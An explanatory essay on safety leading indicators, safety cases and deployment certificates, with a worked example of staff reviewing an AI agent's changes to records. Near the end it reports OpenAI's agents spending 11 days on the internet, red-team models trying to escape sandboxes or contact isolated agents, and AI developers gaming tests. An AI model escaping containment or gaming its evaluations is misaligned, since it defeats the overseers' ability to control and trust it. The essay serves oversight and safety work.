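A company can review a change only if somebody proposes it or notices it. Nobody proposed the changes at the Buncefield depot, where a gauge stuck, or at Percy, where the anaesthetists abandoned their new rule. To catch such changes, an organisation has to know which assumptions its safety depends on and keep checking whether they still hold.

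Telling staff to stay alert is a poor substitute for giving them specific things to look for, as Leveson (2013) argues in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry*. In her view, people can't be "mindful of weak signals" in general, because every workplace produces odd readings and small faults that never lead to an accident. She later defined a leading indicator as a warning sign that an assumption behind a system's safety has failed or become dangerously weak.

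### From a hazard to a check

Her method starts with a hazard analysis called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which she based on her accident model, STAMP. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe four steps in their handbook for engineers:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, and restate each hazard as a safety requirement.
2. Draw the safety control structure, showing who controls what and what feedback they get.
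3. Ask how each control action could cause a hazard. A tank operator might not close the valve when the tank is full, might open it at a dangerous moment, might close it too late, or might stop turning it before it is fully shut.
4. Work out why that could happen. The operator might close the valve too late because the gauge sticks, for example.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA has found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many others. Leveson created the method, so comparisons by people with no stake in it would be more convincing.

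The designers then write down the assumptions behind each requirement. Leveson did this for TCAS, a device in airliners that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Its designers assumed that airliners fly no faster than 600 knots, so TCAS has to cope with two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots. It also has to cope with 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. The designers expected traffic to reach that density by 1990 and assumed that it would get no denser for 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on this assumption, and somebody has to redo them if traffic gets denser.

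Each assumption then needs protection. A "shaping action" makes it less likely to fail, as when a drying agent keeps moisture from corroding a tank. A "hedging action" prepares for failure, as when an automatic shutdown takes over if the operator misses a high level. A "signpost" is a foreseeable event that should trigger a new check, such as a decision to let aircraft fly closer together. Organisations must check other assumptions while the system runs, using audits, surveys or data the equipment records automatically. For every leading indicator, Leveson wants a record of the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it has failed. The organisation should also decide in advance who checks each assumption and who follows up.

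A mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 shows how simple some of these checks could be. The control centre was supposed to have two controllers on duty, but for some time it had left one to work alone at night. TCAS's designers had also decided that pilots should obey the device if it conflicted with a controller's instructions. They relied on airlines to train pilots to do this, but the airline involved had not done so for a long time. According to Leveson, apparently either nobody was assigned to check this training or the people responsible weren't doing it. A duty roster and a training record would have revealed both problems. The design relied on the staffing and the training, so people could have known to check them without foreseeing the collision.

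### Why Leveson rejects general indicators and probability estimates

Oil and chemical companies have spent decades looking for a few measures that would warn of accidents at any plant, such as overdue maintenance, small leaks or the failure rate of equipment. Leveson thinks they may have made little progress because no such measures exist. Overdue maintenance is a bad sign almost anywhere, but it can't reveal that a tank now holds a liquid that needs more room to expand. A general measure can also track the wrong danger, since a refinery can reduce slips and falls while its pressure valves rust. The official report on major incidents at BP's Grangemouth site suggested that companies could gain false confidence by concentrating on injuries to individual workers.

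No organisation can check everything, so many rank possible failures by likelihood and severity and ignore the unlikely ones. Leveson objects that the estimates are often badly wrong for new technology. The estimate for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787 was one failure in 10 million flight hours, but two happened in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two failures that early would have been about 1 in 74,000. Separate groups assessing the same system can also reach very different figures.

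Leveson would instead ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. If it could, the organisation should consider checking it, giving priority to the assumptions whose failure would do the most harm. She admits that plausibility can look like probability under another name, and she dismisses some possible events, such as a meteorite hitting an aircraft, as too implausible to consider. But her question makes people think about how an assumption could fail, and it doesn't produce a precise-looking number that nobody challenges.

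Her objection is weaker for familiar equipment. She accepts that probability estimates cause little controversy when a system resembles earlier ones and there is enough data. For example, a plant that has tested its gauges every week for 20 years has good reason to use their failure rate.

### A worked example: approving an AI agent's actions

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to correct its customer records. The agent proposes each change, and an employee must approve it before it takes effect. The hazard is that the agent deletes or alters records it shouldn't, so the requirement is that no harmful change takes effect.

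In STPA, the reviewers' decisions would count as control actions. A reviewer might approve a harmful change, or approve a deletion before the backup has finished. They might also give the agent blanket permission for one job and forget to withdraw it afterwards. Reviewers could make these mistakes because they have too many proposals to read, or because managers criticise anyone who delays the work. The company therefore writes down its assumption that reviewers read every proposal and are free to reject it.

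The company protects this assumption by making the approval screen show exactly which records would change. Daily backups let staff reverse mistakes, and the company retests its reviewers whenever it installs a new version of the agent. It also tracks two indicators, the median time reviewers spend on a proposal and the share of planted errors they catch. The safety manager plants these errors by adding 50 harmful proposals to the queue each month, and the software blocks them even if a reviewer approves them.

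The company agrees on the responses before the agent starts work:

- If the median review time falls below 60 seconds, the team leader must find out why within a week.
- If reviewers catch fewer than 85 per cent of the planted errors, every deletion needs a second reviewer from the next day.
- If they catch fewer than 75 per cent, the safety manager withdraws the agent's ability to change records, and staff make the changes by hand. The agent gets it back only after reviewers catch at least 90 per cent in a new test.

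| Month | Proposals per reviewer per day | Median review time | Planted errors caught | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 90 seconds | 46 of 50 (92%) | None |
| 2 | 45 | 80 seconds | 47 of 50 (94%) | None |
| 3 | 55 | 65 seconds | 45 of 50 (90%) | None |
| 4 | 72 | 50 seconds | 41 of 50 (82%) | Team leader investigates; deletions need a second reviewer |
| 5 | 105 | 34 seconds | 36 of 50 (72%) | Agent can no longer change records |
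| 6 | 50, under a new limit | 73 seconds | 45 of 50 (90%) | Agent can change records again |

By month 5, reviewers in this company still spend about an hour a day on approvals, but the agent gives them more than twice as much to read in that hour. Nobody decides to check less carefully. Reviewers still approve every change, so an inspector who looked only for missing approvals would find nothing wrong.

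Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of errors on average would still fall below 85 per cent by chance in about one month in eight, but below 75 per cent in only about one in 1,000. It therefore makes sense for the 85 per cent threshold to trigger a minor response and the 75 per cent threshold a drastic one.

Short review times are a warning here, but for NASA's Independent Technical Authority, Leveson suggests watching for longer approval times, because engineers who wait too long may start to work around the authority. An organisation that copied "review time" as an indicator without the assumption behind it could easily watch for a change in the wrong direction.

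### Measuring departure from an approved level of risk

Engineers traditionally write a safety case to get a system approved, and it describes how they expect the system to work. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, propose linking the safety case's measurable claims to operating data, so that people can see how far the risk has moved from the approved level. They call this movement practical drift, using the term more broadly than Snook does.

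The example is an aircraft that steers itself while taxiing, using a neural network to work out its position from camera images. Its safeguards are meant to stop it running off the side of the runway. One of them, perception failover, is supposed to disengage the neural network if something hides the painted centre line. If the aircraft still strays too far, emergency braking is the last defence.

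All the numbers are illustrative. Before approval, the failover works in 24 of 32 tests, so its estimated reliability is 75 per cent. The centre line is hidden in about 5 per cent of taxi operations. Combined with figures for the other safeguards, these give an approved baseline of about a 1.6 in 100,000 chance that the aircraft leaves the runway.

To get aircraft off the runway faster, the operators then let the neural network keep control for longer before the failover acts. In the next ten taxi operations, the failover violates its original requirement four times. Denney and Pai combine these results with the earlier tests:

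(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42 ≈ 71 per cent

This is a simple case of Bayesian updating, in which new data adjust an earlier estimate without replacing it. They also raise the estimate for a hidden centre line from 5 to 6.7 per cent. The chance of leaving the runway is now about 2.4 in 100,000, and they express the change as a ratio:

risk ratio = current probability / approved probability = 2.386 / 1.5998 ≈ 1.49

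The accident stays in the same broad category of the engineers' risk classification table, so a manager who looked only at the category would see no change. The operators then relax the emergency braking as well, and the estimate rises to about 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the baseline. The aircraft no longer meets its safety target, even though it may never have run off the runway.

Denney and Pai insist that the operators keep counting failures against the original requirement, even after they relax the safeguard. Otherwise the measurement would become meaningless, as the temperature alarm at Bhopal did when the plant raised the alarm's threshold.

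The example also shows how little a small sample can establish. The indicator for the failover allows no more than two failures in ten operations, but a failover exactly as reliable as in the tests would exceed that limit 47 per cent of the time. The calculation also seems inconsistent, because the reliability estimate counts all ten operations as needing the failover, while the estimate of how often the centre line is hidden counts only four. Using the same number in both estimates, anywhere from four to ten, would make the rise in risk larger than 1.49.

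Denney and Pai acknowledge that people may doubt calculated probabilities of very rare events. They see the ratio as a step towards avoiding that problem because it measures relative risk, but it still depends on the model's list of causes and safeguards. If the engineers leave out a cause, as Boeing left the cockpit alarms out of its simulator tests, they won't discover the omission from data about the other causes.

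### Safety cases for AI systems

Safety cases for AI are newer, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about using them for the most advanced systems as "nascent". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a case could go out of date quickly. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training or releasing it. Many systems have no agreed right answers to test against, so evaluators compare them with people or older systems that nobody formally certified. Updates by an outside supplier, like those that could affect the hiring software, add to the problem.

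A safety case can be divided into claims, evidence and arguments. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot help a novice write a computer virus. The evidence could be a series of failed attempts, and the argument would explain why those attempts were a hard enough test. If a later attempt succeeds, the developer can see which claims depended on the earlier failures.

Lee and colleagues propose a scheme in which developers keep updating the safety case, a government body or accredited outsider checks it, and a registry stores the approved versions. The registry would give auditors the old versions they need to spot a weakened requirement.

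In its September 2026 proposal on training runs, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and how to investigate incidents in which models misbehave.

By November, OpenAI was continuously testing one assumption such a case would need. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. Like the planted errors, these attempts can reveal a weak safeguard before an accident does. A failed escape is good evidence only if the attacking models try hard and are at least as capable as the models the sandbox will have to hold.

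### Permission that can lapse

A system can keep running after its safety case has gone out of date. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate that would end when its conditions are no longer met. Each certificate would cover one AI system for one use in one jurisdiction, such as sorting patients in a European hospital. Assessors would score the system on risk, alignment with its intended purpose, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records. In high-risk uses, the system would have to reach the threshold on every score, so high accuracy could not make up for a missing off switch.

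The certificate would have an expiry date. The authority could suspend or revoke it earlier after a serious incident or a change beyond the approved scope, or if evidence was found to be inaccurate or the rules became stricter. Insurers could refuse to cover a system without a valid certificate. As with a submarine under SUBSAFE, permission to operate would depend on the system's present condition as well as its original approval.

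Saparning reports no trial of the scheme. He argues that digital fingerprints on the records would expose fake audits, but they can show only that someone altered a record after it was filed. If someone originally entered a false result, as the Navy's steel supplier did with its strength tests, that result would get a valid fingerprint. Automatic suspension could also be dangerous. A hospital that relies on AI to sort emergency patients needs staff who can do the work without it as soon as the certificate lapses.

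OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing its own training and tests is a narrower version of the idea. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If it meets both targets, the activity should stop within about an hour, compared with the 11 days that OpenAI's agents spent on the internet in July.

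### Audits, incident reports and investigations

Indicators cover only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, so an organisation also needs ways to discover unwritten ones. An auditor of the customer-records company might track what happens to some rejected proposals. If they return to the queue until somebody approves them, reviewers can reject them only in theory, and neither indicator would show it. Auditors need enough independence to report such a finding. Saparning writes that AI companies often choose their own auditors and that the audits are often too narrow. SUBSAFE, by contrast, draws most of each audit team from other organisations.

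Incident reports can describe problems that nobody thought to measure, but they cover only events that have already happened, and people don't report all of their errors. A fall in the number of reports may mean that the work has become safer or that staff are reporting fewer of their errors. Comparing the reports with another record can help distinguish the two. For example, airlines collect flight data automatically. If the data showed 20 hard landings in a month and pilots had reported five, the airline would know that its reports were incomplete.

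Leveson wants any occurrence of a hazard to trigger a complete review of the safety engineering that was meant to prevent it, even if no accident follows. Suppose a reviewer lets the agent delete 3,000 records and staff restore them from a backup an hour later. The company has lost almost nothing, but a safeguard has failed. Investigators should ask whether an indicator could have warned staff, whether anyone checked it and whether anyone acted on it. If no indicator existed, they should find out why the hazard analysis didn't identify one, because the same mistake may have caused the analysis to miss other assumptions.

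### Do indicators predict accidents?

Collecting more measurements is not enough to predict an accident. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the shuttle programme just before it lost Columbia, and Leveson writes that none of them helped to predict the loss. She uses this to argue for choosing indicators systematically, but the example doesn't show that systematically chosen indicators would have done better.

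Leveson also describes a trial at a drinking-water plant, where researchers used a method based on STPA to identify 43 warning signs, six of which the staff already used. Managers and staff considered 14 signs important enough to add to the plant's safety system. The trial suggests that the method can find signs that experienced people think are worth watching, but not that those signs come before accidents. Leveson calls her experience with TCAS anecdotal and asks for more careful evaluations.

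It would be hard to prove directly that an indicator predicts major accidents. Suppose that 1 plant in 1,000 has a major accident each year, and that an indicator gives a warning at 90 per cent of the plants that are about to have one and at 10 per cent of the others. Only about 1 in 110 of the plants with a warning would then have an accident that year. Researchers would have to follow thousands of plants to measure this, and most managers would see only false alarms. A useful indicator might also look worse than it is, because managers who acted on it would sometimes prevent the accident.

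It is much easier to test whether an indicator detects the failure of its assumption. The company with the AI agent could compare its two indicators within a few months. If reviewers who spend 30 seconds on a proposal catch as many planted errors as those who spend 90, review time is a poor indicator and the company should stop using it.

People can also improve a measurement without improving safety. Reviewers who know that managers track how long they spend on each proposal can leave one open without reading it. They could catch every planted error by rejecting everything, so the company should also count how many harmless proposals they reject. If the planted errors all look alike, reviewers may learn to recognise them and still miss real ones.

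Saparning warns that once a test becomes a condition for selling an AI system, developers optimise the system to pass it. He would require good results on several separate measures and let regulators raise the thresholds when they discover gaming. This would make gaming harder, but a developer could still train a system for each test, so assessors would need some tests that the developer has not seen.

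### Why a warning needs someone with the power to act

The auditors at Bhopal gave a clear warning, but the company did not correct the problems. Leveson attributes some failures of this kind to "defensive avoidance", the tendency to dismiss a warning that is stressful or conflicts with other goals. She recommends agreeing on the response before the warning comes. The customer-records company chose its 75 per cent threshold before anyone depended on the agent to meet a deadline. In month 5, the safety manager only has to apply the rule. Without the rule, she would have to persuade the head of operations to give up the agent in the busiest month so far.

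The safety manager also needs some independence from the people who bear the cost of stopping. Leveson suggests that an organisation may have to give the job of monitoring and acting to an independent body rather than to its project managers. But that independence can erode. NASA set up its Independent Technical Authority after the loss of Columbia, and Leveson and Thomas report that GAO, the investigative office of Congress, later documented that the authority had gradually weakened.

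An organisation should therefore treat the power to stop work as another assumption to check. The customer-records company could record each month in which reviewers caught fewer than 75 per cent of the planted errors, and whether the agent then lost its access. If someone overrules the safety manager, she should tell the board, even if no customer has lost any data.
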